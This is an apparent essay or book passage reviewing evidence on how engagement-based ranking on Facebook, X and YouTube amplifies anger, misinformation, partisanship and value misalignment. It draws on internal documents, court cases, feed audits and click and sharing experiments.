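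Nieman Lab (2021) describes a 2019 report, based on the platform's data, that the change had pushed up articles on abortion, religion and guns. Facebook's data scientists also found that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts. This is only a correlation, since such posts might spread by resharing under any ranking. Staff also tested the formula itself. One part of it raised posts that people were likely to comment on or share further down a chain of reshares. When staff reduced that part for political and health posts, less false content spread, and Facebook adopted this for both kinds of post in the spring of 2020. Altering one term therefore changed the attribute, which directly supports the first premise of the argument from precedent. Hagey and Horwitz don't report how large the reduction was.

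Anna Stepanov, who led the team working on such fixes, proposed extending this one to other topics. She wrote in an April 2020 memo that Zuckerberg was open to testing it but would not launch it if it materially reduced the interaction metric. The memo is not evidence that the fix would have reduced the metric. Facebook's spokesman replied that ranking was not the source of the world's divisions, which had been growing for decades. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said that people exploit any optimisation and that a team existed to deal with it. Neither reply conflicts with the test result. In 2021 Facebook stopped using predicted comments and shares to rank political posts higher.

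### The angry reaction

Facebook added five emoji reactions to the like button in 2016, and from 2017 each counted for five likes in the ranking. A staff member warned that favouring controversial posts might let in more spam, abuse and clickbait, and a colleague agreed that it was possible. *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) reports that in 2019 data scientists found angry reactions were much more frequent on misinformation, toxic posts and low-quality news. Facebook had already cut all the reactions to four likes in 2018. It cut them to one and a half in 2020, and that September it set the angry reaction to zero and raised "love" and "sad" to two.

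Users then saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, and were as active as before. Of all the recorded changes to Facebook's weights, this one gives the clearest sign that a weight had been promoting something nobody at the company wanted. However, Merrill and Oremus don't give the sizes of the effects. Facebook also adjusted other signals around that time, for example by no longer counting single-character comments, so the change to the angry reaction's weight may not account for the whole improvement.

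The Cato Institute objected that Facebook had given every emoji the same weight and that people used "love" far more often than "angry". In a typical week users clicked "angry" 429 million times, "love" 11 billion times and "like" 63 billion times. At five points for an emoji reaction and one for a like, anger supplied less than 2% of the points from these three buttons. Cato is right that Facebook did not single anger out, but angry reactions could still supply most of the points for particular posts. A post with 1,000 likes and 400 angry reactions would score 3,000 points, three times as many as from the likes alone.

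The weight also worked against users who tried to steer their feeds. Zuckerberg once encouraged people to click "angry" to show that they disliked something, but the click made Facebook show them similar posts more often. These users had noticed the attribute and were acting on a considered preference. They did not know what the click did and had little chance of finding out, because Facebook had said publicly that reactions counted only "a little more than likes".

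Facebook often demoted a suspect post by halving its score, but this did not always work. The average post scored a few hundred points, yet in 2019 a data scientist discovered that scores had no upper limit and that a few reached a billion. A post with a billion points stayed at the top of the feed even after its score was halved.

### The "bad for the world" tests

In 2020 Facebook asked users whether posts they had seen were good or bad for the world. Posts that reached many people were more likely to be rated bad. The pattern was strongest in the 1% or 2% of posts with the widest reach, according to an internal analysis that Cunningham and colleagues cite.

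Roose, Isaac and Frenkel (2020), in *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth*, describe what the team did next, based on a summary that staff posted internally that November. The team trained a model to predict which posts users would call bad for the world, and demoted those posts. Objectionable content became less visible, but people opened Facebook less often. According to the summary, the team responded to this drop by trying a different approach, demoting a larger set of posts less strongly. This left more objectionable posts in people's feeds but did not reduce visits or time spent, and Facebook adopted it. Facebook's spokesman replied that the company never makes a change to the News Feed solely because of its effect on time spent.

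The most natural explanation for the fall in visits is that people come back for posts they condemn. But the model's errors may also have demoted posts that people liked, and a person can think a politician's speech is bad for the world and still want to know about it. Former employees have also claimed that Facebook chose the survey question because the answers matched its existing measures of misinformation, which would mean the choice was not neutral. Roose and colleagues don't report how much visits fell or how long the test ran. The length matters because YouTube's result reversed within three months.

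### Ranking on other signals

Facebook saw a similar reversal when it removed some of the quality terms from its ranking for a random group of users. The largest effect came from no longer penalising clickbait and pages full of advertisements. After a month these users saw about 0.4% more posts than others, but after two years they were less active than others. Companies that choose between versions by testing them for a week or two will therefore tend to keep some low-quality content that loses them users later. In both cases, measuring over a longer period favoured better content, as in the model of Kleinberg and colleagues, where users leave a platform that does them no good.

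Removing the ranking does not solve the problem. Techdirt's *When Facebook Turned Off Its News Feed Algorithm* (2021) reports that in February 2018 a Facebook researcher turned it off almost entirely for 0.05% of users. Engagement dropped, posts from groups rose to the top and people hid 50% more posts, so the ranking had evidently been filtering out many posts they disliked. Facebook nevertheless earned more from advertising during the test. In a presentation that May, described in Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin's *Here’s What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, one employee argued that because ranking hides posts from friends with whom people have little in common, people accept more such friends and then share fewer personal posts. Colleagues disputed this in the comments.

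The companies disagree about whether engagement and quality conflict in general. Zuckerberg wrote in 2018 that the closer a post comes to the limit of what Facebook allows, the more people engage with it, even when they say afterwards that they dislike it. Goodrow writes that YouTube has no evidence that borderline videos are more engaging on average, and adds that flat-earth videos get far fewer views than other videos about the shape of the Earth. But views depend on how often YouTube recommends a video, and YouTube demotes flat-earth videos, so the comparison is weak evidence of how people react when they see one.

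Many workshop participants had found that posts with high predicted engagement tended to be of lower quality, especially in politics and health. They also knew that data from ranked feeds can exaggerate this pattern, because selection can make engagement and quality look negatively correlated, as it did with quality and sensationalism in the worked example.

Five of the seven platforms at the workshop were using surveys about individual posts, usually by training a model to predict the answers. One platform reported a typical correlation of 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, so its model accounts for about 4% of the variation. Weak predictions can still help across many posts. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook added predicted answers to "Is this post worth your time?" to its ranking of political content, and views of misinformation fell by 12%. It also tried predicting who would click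 the small X that dismisses a post, which cut viral inflammatory content by 8% to 10%. Users did not have to identify misinformation or count angry posts in either case.

Cunningham and colleagues favour wider use of such signals, although they know of no clear public evidence that surveys keep users on a platform. Based partly on the academic experiments run with Meta in 2020, they also report that ranking changes typically move broad measures such as well-being and polarization by less than 0.05 standard deviations within six months. They caution that tests on individual users cannot measure effects on publishers or on society as a whole.

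### What the courts have added

Meta, Facebook's parent company, had to defend its recent changes when the Federal Trade Commission accused it of holding a monopoly, and Judge James Boasberg ruled in its favor in November 2025. The commission had argued that users wanted more posts from friends. Boasberg wrote that users say so in surveys, but experiments show that they want short videos chosen for them, as quoted in Pixel Envy's *Meta Prevails in U.S. Antitrust Case*. The court redacted the results of those experiments, so nobody outside the case can tell whether Meta measured anything besides use. The court also gave little weight to surveys of opinion about Meta because it thought they reflected the tone of media coverage, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal District Court Rejects the FTC’s Monopolization Case Against Meta Platforms*.

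Boasberg treats behaviour as the better guide to what people want. That may be enough to decide whether a company has a monopoly, but it doesn't answer the question about the party guest and the bowl of chips. A 2021 Facebook experiment that came up at the trial leaves the same question open. According to *Getting people to share more with their friends isn’t always worthwhile*, the experiment got users to post more of their own content, but they spent less time on the app, opened it less often and scored lower on meaningful social interactions. The users may have caught up with their friends and left satisfied, or they may have missed posts they cared about more, such as those from a support group.

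Several trials in 2026 concerned harm to young people. Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026) reports that in March a Los Angeles jury found both companies negligent in the case of a woman who had started using YouTube at 6 and Instagram at 11. The companies had argued that their services could not be blamed for complex mental health problems. The verdict covers the products' design as a whole, including features such as endless scrolling, so it does not show what the ranking added to anyone's feed. According to Platformer's *The infinite scroll goes on trial*, Zuckerberg testified that Instagram now aims for "utility" and "value" instead of time spent. Even if those are the company's goals, the ranking formula could still reward predicted watching time.

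The Next Web's *Tennessee tells jury Meta knew Instagram harmed teens and stayed silent* reports that Tennessee opened its own case in July with a 2017 document in which Meta staff called Instagram's core features "inherently at odds with well-being". The phrase is the employees' judgement and is not accompanied by a measured effect. The parties settled before a verdict.

Documents released through litigation are as selected as leaked ones. Plaintiffs look for the most damaging ones, and Meta has tried to keep many sealed. In June a federal judge called the number of its sealing requests "shocking", according to Law360's *Meta, State AGs Criticized As Social Media MDL Trial Nears*. Meta may also never have collected some of the relevant evidence. Law360's *Meta Docs Reveal Plan To Discredit Teen-Harm Critic Haidt* reports that documents unsealed in October indicate Meta had rebuffed proposals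 from its own staff to study how social media affects teenagers' health.

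## Audits that compare a ranked feed with an unranked one

Outside researchers cannot run a holdout, but some platforms give each user both a ranked feed and a reverse-chronological one. In an audit, volunteers install a browser extension that records the posts each feed would show them, and the researchers measure how the two sets differ.

### What the baseline controls for

Both feeds come from the same person at the same time, so they reflect the same news and the same choice of accounts. Someone who follows only angry commentators will have two angry feeds, and the audit may find no amplification. Earlier studies often lacked this control. They found that emotional posts got more likes and shares, but Milli and colleagues point out that users might simply have chosen to follow emotional accounts.

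The chronological baseline doesn't show what a user would have seen if the platform had never ranked posts, because people tend to follow accounts they find in their ranked feed, and those accounts' posts then appear in the chronological feed too. Suppose that without ranking, three out of ten posts in a user's feed would have been angry, but she has since followed several commentators whom the ranking showed her. Her chronological feed now has five angry posts out of ten, and her ranked feed has six. An audit would find a difference of one, although the ranking added three. This could happen on X, where a 2026 experiment found that the ranked feed changed whom people followed.

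The feeds can also differ for reasons that have little to do with the order of posts. A ranked feed may include posts from accounts the user doesn't follow, and a chronological feed gives more space to accounts that post often.

### Anger on Twitter in early 2023

In February 2023, Milli and colleagues collected the first ten tweets from each of their 806 users' two feeds. The extension covered the screen during collection so that users did not read the tweets beforehand. Each user then rated all of the roughly twenty tweets from their feeds, mixed together in random order. For each tweet, they judged the author's emotions and their own, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it. They answered further questions if they considered the tweet political.

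The table gives the main differences in standard deviations, a measure of how much each rating varied in the chronological feeds.

| Rating | Engagement-based feed relative to chronological |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets only | +0.75 |
| Sadness expressed | +0.22 |
| Anxiety expressed | +0.23 |
| Author's hostility to the opposing political side | +0.24 |
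| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 |
| Happiness felt by the reader | +0.12 |
| Reader's view of the other side | −0.17 |
| Reader's view of their own side | +0.08 |
| Reader wants tweets like this | +0.06 |
| Reader wants tweets like this, political tweets only | −0.18 |

In the engagement-based feeds, 62% of political tweets expressed anger, compared with 52% in the chronological feeds, and 46% expressed hostility to the other side, compared with 38%. That is about one more angry tweet and slightly less than one more hostile tweet in every ten political tweets. The ratings show that readers could recognise anger in individual tweets, but they could easily miss the increase across a whole feed.

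Readers may misjudge an author's emotions, particularly if the author belongs to the other party, so Milli and colleagues also had GPT-4, a language model, answer the questions about the tweets. It could read only the text, not the images or links. Its answers showed differences in the same direction as the readers' answers. The researchers had registered their hypotheses and analysis in advance, and every statistically significant difference remained significant after they corrected for testing 26 outcomes. They were wrong about one prediction, that the ranked feed would leave readers happier and less angry, sad or anxious. They had reasoned that platforms want people to come back, but readers felt more of all four emotions.

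Tweets from the reader's political opponents made up 16% of the political tweets in the ranked feed, against 11% in the chronological feed. The share from the reader's own side was only slightly higher in the ranked feed, at 50% against 48%. Readers saw more of their opponents in the ranked feed and thought worse of them afterwards. That lower opinion was an immediate reaction to individual tweets and may not have lasted.

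The participants were recruited from a crowd-working site and had to be willing to install an extension. They were younger than Twitter users in a national election survey, and more of them were Democrats. Of the participants, 53% were aged 18 to 34, compared with 33% of the survey's Twitter users. Participants also rated every tweet in turn, whereas someone scrolling may skip most tweets and remember only one or two.

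### A feed ranked by what users say they want

Twitter's internal tests had found that people spent more time on the platform with the ranked feed than with the chronological one, so their behaviour suggested that they preferred it. Users' own answers support this only weakly for tweets as a whole and contradict it for political tweets. Any benefit from the ranking must have come from tweets about other subjects, such as hobbies or jokes.

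Milli and colleagues re-ranked each user's tweets by the user's stated preferences to see what would change. A tweet scored 1 if the user wanted more like it, 0 if the user was indifferent and −1 if the user did not want it. The ten highest-scoring tweets formed a simulated feed, with ties broken at random. This feed contained less anger, sadness, anxiety, partisanship and hostility than the engagement-based feed, and more happiness.

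Nearly all of the reduction in hostility across the sample came from removing attacks on the reader's own side, while the share of tweets attacking the other side stayed about the same. Suppose a Democrat's engagement-based feed includes two tweets attacking Democrats, which she doesn't want, and two attacking Republicans, which she is content with. Ranking by her answers removes the attacks on Democrats and keeps the attacks on Republicans, which halves the hostility in her feed. The feed became less partisan mainly because it lost tweets from opponents. Ranking by readers' answers made no significant difference to what they thought of either side.

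When asked, readers therefore still accepted part of the hostility that engagement-based ranking amplified, so that part was not hidden from them, however bad it may be for other people. A quick survey answer isn't the same as careful reflection, but the result weakens the idea that users would get rid of divisive posts if a platform asked them.

The simulation had a very limited choice of tweets, because half of them had already been selected for engagement. Readers might have welcomed polite tweets from the other side if the pool had contained more of them. Many tweets also had equal scores. When the researchers broke these ties in favour of tweets that were not hostile to the other side, the feed became much less hostile, yet it met users' stated preferences just as well and did not show them more of their own side's tweets. At least in this small pool, much of the hostility appeared because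 the ranking did not penalise it, rather than because users had asked for it.

### What an audit cannot attribute to the objective

Other audits of Twitter also found that its ranking favoured provocative material. According to Milli and colleagues, Bouchaud and colleagues (2023) found more emotional tweets in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King’s Court* (2025) covers the same month as Milli and colleagues' audit but compares accounts instead of individual tweets. It found that the ranking gave more visibility to accounts that posted more agitating content. The ranking also gave more visibility to right-leaning accounts, whether the user was a Democrat, a Republican or an independent.

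Elon Musk, who had bought Twitter a few months earlier, received disproportionately more exposure in the ranked feed, and accounts he replied to or retweeted also gained exposure. The ranking system might have promoted Musk's posts because they drew engagement, or someone at the company might have boosted them by hand. Comparing feeds cannot distinguish these explanations, because it measures the combined effect of the whole system, including its predictions, weights, filters and any special treatment. The first premise of the argument from precedent is about the training objective, so an audit supports it only if there is further reason to think the objective caused the difference.

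The political tilt, at least, existed before Musk bought Twitter. In *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (2022), Huszár and colleagues compared users who had ranked feeds with a group Twitter had kept on a chronological feed. The ranking amplified the mainstream right more than the mainstream left in six of seven countries, but they found no evidence that it favoured parties at the extremes over moderate ones. A ranking can therefore favour one side, or angry posts, without favouring extremism.

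### Posts at odds with users' values

Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, studied the values expressed in posts on X, a broader question than whether a feed is angry. They recruited 715 American users of X in September and October 2024, matching the sample to the population by ethnicity, gender and party. Participants answered a questionnaire on 19 basic values, such as tradition, caring and concern for nature, from a scheme by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. A language model trained on people's judgements labelled the values expressed in posts. People often disagree about which values a post expresses, so the method allowed for differences between readers.

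The study looked only at posts from accounts each participant followed, and measured which of those posts were more likely to reach the ranked For You feed. This keeps the effect of ranking separate from the effect of adding posts by strangers, but it leaves the second effect unmeasured.

Of the four broad groups of values, the ranking most boosted what Schwartz calls conservation, which covers tradition, security and obedience to rules. It gave a smaller boost to openness to change. It demoted posts about status and power, and demoted posts about caring for others and for nature even more.

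Epstein and colleagues then ranked the 19 values by their importance to each participant and by how much the feed amplified them. They compared the two rankings using a rank correlation, which is 1 if the rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

| Compared with the user's own values | All | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts by followed accounts | 0.30 | about the same | about the same |
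| What the ranking amplifies | −0.15 | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| What the ranking amplifies, replication | not given | −0.20 | 0.04 |

People in both parties followed accounts that roughly matched their values, but the ranking then moved their feeds in a somewhat different direction. The difference between the parties also appeared in a second, preregistered study. The result for Republicans alone was less consistent, changing from slightly negative in the first study to slightly positive in the second. The ranking probably ran against Democrats' values and was close to neutral for Republicans'. Participants in both parties thought the ranking matched their values better than it did.

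A correlation of −0.15 is weak. The analysis also appears to use the same amplification figure for each value across all users. If so, a feed that favoured tradition and security over caring and nature for everyone would produce a negative correlation for anyone who puts caring first, even if X had not worked out what each person objects to and shown it to them.

*Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) describes a related test in which participants chose the values they wanted to see and a language model re-ranked their feeds to match. The resulting order was unrelated to the engagement-based order, so the existing ranking gave users neither more nor less of what they wanted than chance would. The paper also describes engagement-based feeds as prioritizing individualistic values, whereas Epstein and colleagues found the strongest amplification for tradition and security,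 which Schwartz classes as collectivist. These findings are compatible because the first concerns what a feed contains and the second concerns how it differs from a baseline. For example, posts about personal success may fill a feed simply because people write so many of them.

### The role of replies

Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies cause the mismatch. They recorded what participants did on X for 24 hours after the feeds were collected. Participants tended to like and repost posts that fitted their values, with correlations of 0.25 for likes and 0.41 for reposts among Democrats, and 0.22 and 0.28 among Republicans. For replies, the correlation was close to zero, at −0.07 for Democrats and 0.06 for Republicans.

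Replies made up only 6.8% of these reactions, but they could supply about two thirds of the total score. This assumes that a reply counted 27 times as much as a like, as in the documentation from 2023, and that all the other reactions were likes. Epstein and colleagues propose a feedback loop in which a Democrat replies to a post to object to it, the model learns that this user replies to such posts, and the feed shows more of them, which leads to more objections. Republicans would be less exposed to the loop because the posts they reply to are closer to their own values.

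The evidence for the loop is weaker than the evidence for the mismatch. The researchers had value labels for 961 reactions by 149 people. If 6.8% of those were replies, the finding about replies rests on about 65. The correlations for replies are also close to zero, so people were replying with little regard to whether posts matched their own values, rather than seeking out posts that opposed them. A system that learned from such replies alone would probably end up nearly neutral, but the ranking's mismatch with Democrats' values was three times as large as the mismatch in their replies. Something else probably contributed. It may have been the behaviour of other users, because posts popular across the platform tended to fit Republicans' values better. It may also have been time spent lingering on posts, which X's model also predicts. Epstein and colleagues say that the loop still has to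 be tested in an experiment.

Some accounts of the study overstated its results. Stanford University's *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage* says that people engage more with posts they disagree with than with posts they agree with. The figures for likes and reposts, which made up over 90% of the reactions, show the opposite. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) describes the amplified posts as ragebait, but the researchers measured values, not anger or intent to provoke. A post praising strict rules may conflict with a reader's values without angering them. Epstein told 404 Media that the study was observational and declined to speculate about why the parties differed. X might carry more right-wing posts, or Democrats might be more inclined to argue with posts they dislike.

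### The response from X's former head of product

X did not answer 404 Media's request for comment. News reports instead quote Nikita Bier, who had run the company's product team. He replied on his own X account on August 18, 2026, the day after the study was published, in a post that Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* quotes in part. Bier wrote that the finding was no longer true. He said that the part of the system that predicts replies had been the largest cause of ragebait in people's feeds, and that the company had known that angry replies led people to see more of it. According to Bier, the company had multiplied the value of a predicted reply by 15 in July when the post came from a friend, and this had cut ragebait about tenfold.

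Bier is not a neutral witness. Engadget's *X's head of product is leaving the company one year after joining* (2026) reports that less than two weeks earlier he had announced he was stepping back from the job but would stay on as an adviser. He did not say how X defined or counted ragebait, and no published data support the tenfold reduction. His admission about replies is more credible than his claim of success because it reflects badly on a product he had run. It also gives a reason from inside the company, which the audit lacked, to connect the tilt with one term of the objective. His account does not contradict the study, whose data were almost two years old by then.

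The fix changes who benefits from replies without separating angry replies from friendly ones. In the invented example, where each reply had a weight of 10, the post about fixing a tap scored 180 and the post about renters scored 330. If a friend had written the post about the tap, the boost would raise its score to 1,580. If the friend had written the post about renters instead, the boost would raise the points from its replies from 500 to 7,500. Its score would then be 7,330, after adding 30 for likes and subtracting 200 for clicks on "not interested". Facebook's 2018 formula also gave extra points for interaction between people who were close, and the complaints about divisive posts followed that change. X's version may work better, because it reduces the advantage of strangers who provoke replies for a living, but one post is not enough evidence of a tenfold improvement.

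### The dispute over YouTube

On YouTube the main worry was that recommendations would lead viewers step by step to extreme videos. Ribeiro and colleagues found some support for this idea in *Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube* (2020). They followed people who commented on political channels and found that many had moved over the years from milder channels to more extreme ones. They also showed that YouTube's recommendations connected some of these channels. But they could not show that recommendations had caused people to move, because people can change their views for many reasons and the recommendations they collected were not personalised for any viewer.

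In *Subscriptions and External Links Help Drive Resentful Users to Alternative and Extremist YouTube Channels* (2023), Chen and colleagues combined survey answers with browsing records from 1,181 Americans in 2020 to trace how viewers reached extremist channels. Most of the viewing was by a small group of people who already had high levels of racial and gender resentment. They often subscribed to the channels or followed links from other sites. People who did not subscribe rarely saw recommendations for these channels and rarely followed the ones they saw.

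Browsing records mix the recommender's influence with the viewer's, since each choice affects the next set of recommendations. Automated accounts can separate the two influences. Haroon and colleagues (2023) trained each of 100,000 such accounts on videos with one political leaning and then had it follow recommendations. The accounts mostly received videos that matched their leaning, and for right-leaning accounts this tendency grew stronger as they followed more recommendations. The videos did not become meaningfully more extreme. The share from channels the researchers classed as problematic, such as those promoting conspiracy theories, grew but never exceeded 2.5%.

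Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2024) added real viewers to this design. Their programs first watched the same videos as a real person, so that YouTube would treat them alike. Some then kept copying the person's choices, while others followed a fixed rule for picking from the recommendations. On average, the programs that followed the rule watched less partisan videos than those that copied people, and the gap was widest for the heaviest consumers of partisan videos. As selectors, these viewers picked more partisan items than the slate alone would have given them, so the recommender had, if anything, a slight moderating effect.

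A program that follows a fixed rule can show what YouTube recommends, but not how a person would react. A recommender that shows a viewer one inflammatory video in twenty could still do harm if the viewer always clicks that one. These studies also don't show what YouTube was like before 2019, when it began to demote borderline videos, so some of the early alarm may have been justified at the time.

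### Why the platforms may differ

The results for Twitter and YouTube conflict less than they appear to, because the researchers looked for different things. Anger is common, and an audit can detect one extra angry tweet in every ten. Because extremist channels are rare, a system could make its recommendations much angrier without recommending more of those channels. This is consistent with the study by Huszár and colleagues, which found no tilt towards extreme parties on Twitter. No study described here has compared the anger in YouTube's recommendations with the anger in the newest videos from a viewer's subscriptions, which would be the closest equivalent to Milli and colleagues' comparison.

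The objectives differ as well. A person can reply to an infuriating post in a few seconds, and if the ranking gives replies a high weight, even an objection raises the post's score. Watching a twenty-minute video takes more commitment, so people probably do it less often just to disagree. YouTube also trains its system on viewers' ratings and has human evaluators identify borderline videos. If these explanations are right, whether a system that learns from human behaviour amplifies anger depends on which behaviour the engineers count, how much weight they give it, and whether the score includes anything that counts against an item.

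## Experiments on what draws clicks, and whether writers adapt

An audit compares whole feeds, so it can't show which property of a post determined its place in the feed. An experiment can come closer by changing a post's wording, or hiding one kind of post, and measuring how people react. The results help predict what engagement-based ranking will favour.

### Headlines for the same story

Upworthy, a news site founded in 2012, pioneered clickbait. Its editors often had to propose 25 headlines for a story. They tested the most promising ones by showing each one to a random group of visitors and counting the clicks. All the headlines in a test led to the same story, so a difference in clicks had to come from the headlines or from chance.

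In *Negativity drives online news consumption*, Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2023) obtained records of 22,743 of these tests and analyzed the 12,448 that had varied the headline. Visitors saw the 53,699 headlines in those tests a total of 205 million times. They registered their predictions before receiving the data, and counted positive and negative words with a standard dictionary. In a headline of average length, about 15 words, each negative word raised the click rate by 2.3% and each positive word lowered it by 1.0%. Upworthy had branded itself as a positive news outlet, so its readers had presumably not come for bad news.

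The effect is small. On average 1.39% of visitors clicked, so a negative word added about three clicks per 10,000 showings. A typical headline in these tests got about 52 clicks, and a negative word would have added one more. If an editor tested two otherwise equally appealing headlines and only one had a negative word, that one would win about 55% of the time. The editor would probably never notice the pattern, but a ranking model trained on millions of clicks could learn it.

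Upworthy randomised whole headlines, not single words, so negative headlines may also have differed in other ways, such as how much suspense they created. In one test, two headlines each contained one negative word, but the one ending "But It Still Crushed Me" drew clicks from 1.10% of visitors and the one with the phrase "Incredibly Troubling" drew clicks from 0.66%.

Matias (2024), who had helped to publish the records, reported that 22% of the tests might not have been properly randomised. For about six months, a fault in the site's cache had probably shown all visitors the same headline for a while before switching them all to the next. Robertson and colleagues repeated their analysis without those tests and got nearly identical results. A second team had compared 24,333 pairs of headlines from the same records and also found that negative emotion words drew clicks. That result held up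 too.

The results for particular emotions fit the usual complaint about outrage less well. Words expressing sadness drew more clicks, and those expressing joy or fear drew fewer. Anger had no clear effect, although an exploratory analysis of mixed emotions linked outrage and disapproval to more clicks. Moral language reduced clicks. A feed ranked on clicks alone might therefore show more sad content without showing much more angry content.

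### What people pass on

Clicking is private, but sharing a post tells other people something about the person who shares it. For *Emotion shapes the diffusion of moralized content in social networks*, Brady, Wills and colleagues (2017) analysed 563,312 tweets about gun control, same-sex marriage and climate change, and counted words that are both moral and emotional, such as "hate". Each additional word of this kind in a tweet was associated with about 20% more retweets, a far larger difference than Upworthy's 2.3%. But the words were not assigned at random, and people who write "hate" may differ from other people in many ways.

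Positive words sometimes spread more than hostile ones. In tweets about same-sex marriage, each positive moral-emotional word was associated with 92% more retweets and each negative one with 13% fewer. Most people tweeting about the subject at the time were celebrating. In tweets about climate change, negative words were associated with 31% more retweets, and positive words made no clear difference. Users seem to have shared whichever emotion matched the mood of the topic.

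Burton, Cruz and Hahn (2021), in *Reconsidering evidence of moral contagion in online social networks*, looked for the same pattern in six other sets of tweets. They found it in two, and in only one after they adjusted for factors such as follower count. To show how easily such data produce false patterns, they also counted the letters X, Y and Z in each tweet. Tweets with more of these letters tended to get more retweets in four of the six sets, and the letters predicted retweets better than moral-emotional words did in five.

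The original team responded to the criticism by repeating its study on a larger sample of 849,266 messages. *Estimating the effect size of moral contagion in online networks* (Brady, Rathje and colleagues, 2025) reports 15% more sharing per moral-emotional word in that sample, and an average of 12% across 27 pooled studies from five laboratories. The correlation seems real, though smaller than the first study suggested. *The Impact of Blame Attribution on Moral Contagion in Controversial Events* found that moral-emotional words strongly helped posts spread when people blamed a problem on individuals, but that the effect weakened or reversed when they blamed society. More data of the same kind can't show that the words cause the sharing, which was the more fundamental part of the criticism.

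Another problem with share counts is that a post the ranking shows to more people will get more shares, even if each reader is no more likely to share it. *Hostility towards outsiders motivates engagement on social media* (Hedrih, 2025) points this out in discussing a study of nearly 3 million posts by American news outlets and members of Congress. Among the politicians' posts, each word referring to the other party was associated with 65% to 180% higher odds of sharing. If the platforms were already promoting such posts, these figures partly measure the effect of the ranking.

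The table compares what drew clicks on Upworthy with what spread on Twitter.

| Language | Clicks on Upworthy headlines | Retweets in the 2017 study |
|---|---|---|
| Sadness | More | Fewer |
| Anger | No clear effect | More on climate change, fewer on same-sex marriage |
| Moral language | Fewer | More if the words are also emotional |

Different emotions drive clicks and shares, so engineers who put more weight on shares and less on clicks would change the mix of emotions in what gets recommended, whether or not they intended to.

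### Hiding toxic posts

*Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues, 2025) tested how hostile posts affect user engagement by hiding them. In the summer of 2022, 742 people installed a browser extension for six weeks. For a random group of them, it hid rude, disrespectful or hostile posts and comments on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. A program estimated the share of readers who would find each text toxic, and the extension hid the text if that share was at least 20%.

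According to a ProMarket article by one of the researchers, people in this group spent about 9% less time on Facebook each day, and saw and clicked fewer advertisements. The effect was weaker on Twitter and weakest on YouTube. Across all three platforms, a combined index of engagement fell by 0.054 standard deviations, a small change. People made up for some of the lost time on other sites, such as Reddit, so a platform that removes toxic posts may lose some of its users' time to competitors that don't.

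The extension left people with fewer comments to read, which may account for part of the drop. To avoid this problem, the researchers also ran a survey experiment with 4,120 people that changed how toxic the posts were instead of hiding them. People who saw more toxic posts were 18% more likely to click through to the comments. The researchers then asked participants how much pay they would want for a later task that involved reading similar posts, since someone who dislikes the posts should ask for more. The answers were mixed, but some toxic posts left people worse off by this measure.

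Toxicity can thus attract clicks from people who would rather not read more of it. That would be expected if people notice the hostility but click out of reflexive curiosity, without weighing it. The answers were mixed, though, so some people may not have minded the toxicity.

The extension also recorded which posts the platforms selected, including those it hid. After six weeks, the platforms were still selecting as many toxic posts for people who had them hidden as for everyone else. Ignoring toxic posts may therefore take a long time to change a feed, although a platform might learn more from a post that someone scrolls past than from one that never appears on the screen.

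### Users with stronger views

In the model by Germano and colleagues, people with extreme views influence the ranking more because they like and share more often, which moves extreme items up for everyone else. D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues (2026) tested a version of this idea with real people in *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*.

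They first showed 432 Americans ten news items about the same event, in random order, from outlets across the political spectrum. Each person clicked on one item and said whether they would like or share it on social media. About half of those with strongly left- or right-wing views said they would like or share it, compared with 30% to 40% of those with moderate or centrist views.

In the next experiment, 1,534 people used lists that changed with every choice. Some lists counted only clicks and were the same for everybody. Others gave a like or share 100 times the weight of a click and adapted separately to users on the left, in the centre and on the right. With the second kind, users on the left and right clicked about 20% more often on items from the outlets furthest to their own side and 15% to 20% less often on centrist news. Users in the centre showed no significant change.

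Every list held the same ten items, so the system could affect choices only by changing the order. Moving an item up one place raised its clicks by about 9%, so the top item got roughly twice as many clicks as an equally appealing item at the bottom. On the adaptive list for right-leaning users, the most right-wing items had an average position of 3.2, compared with 7.7 on the neutral list. Labels showed users each item's political side, but users couldn't see that other people's likes had moved an item up, because the page presented the list simply as search results.

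The experiment changed the weight on likes and the separation of users at the same time. In the researchers' simulations, the separation had the larger effect. The 20% figure also combines moderate users with extreme ones, so it does not show how far the moderates moved. The label "extreme" is broad, covering any outlet that a news-rating site calls left or right, not just far left or far right.

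### Writers who learn what gets likes

People write the posts in a feed, so the feed most closely resembles an AI generator if those people learn what the ranking rewards, because the objective then affects what gets written as well as what gets shown. The models of competing creators show how this could happen, and publishers told Facebook that it had happened to them, but neither source measures how much ordinary users change what they write.

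In *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues analysed 12.7 million tweets from 7,331 Twitter users. They trained a program to recognise moral outrage, which they defined as anger, disgust or contempt at a perceived wrong, combined with blame or a wish to punish. When a user's outraged tweets received twice as many likes and shares as usual, the user expressed 2% to 3% more outrage the next day they tweeted. The estimate controls for how often the person tweeted and for the reactions to their other tweets. The effect was weaker or absent for negative language in general.

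This is a small change, and it would be wrong to compound it daily. Users who had been tweeting longer responded less to new feedback, perhaps because they had already learned what their followers liked. For the same reason, the daily figure may understate how much people had changed since they joined.

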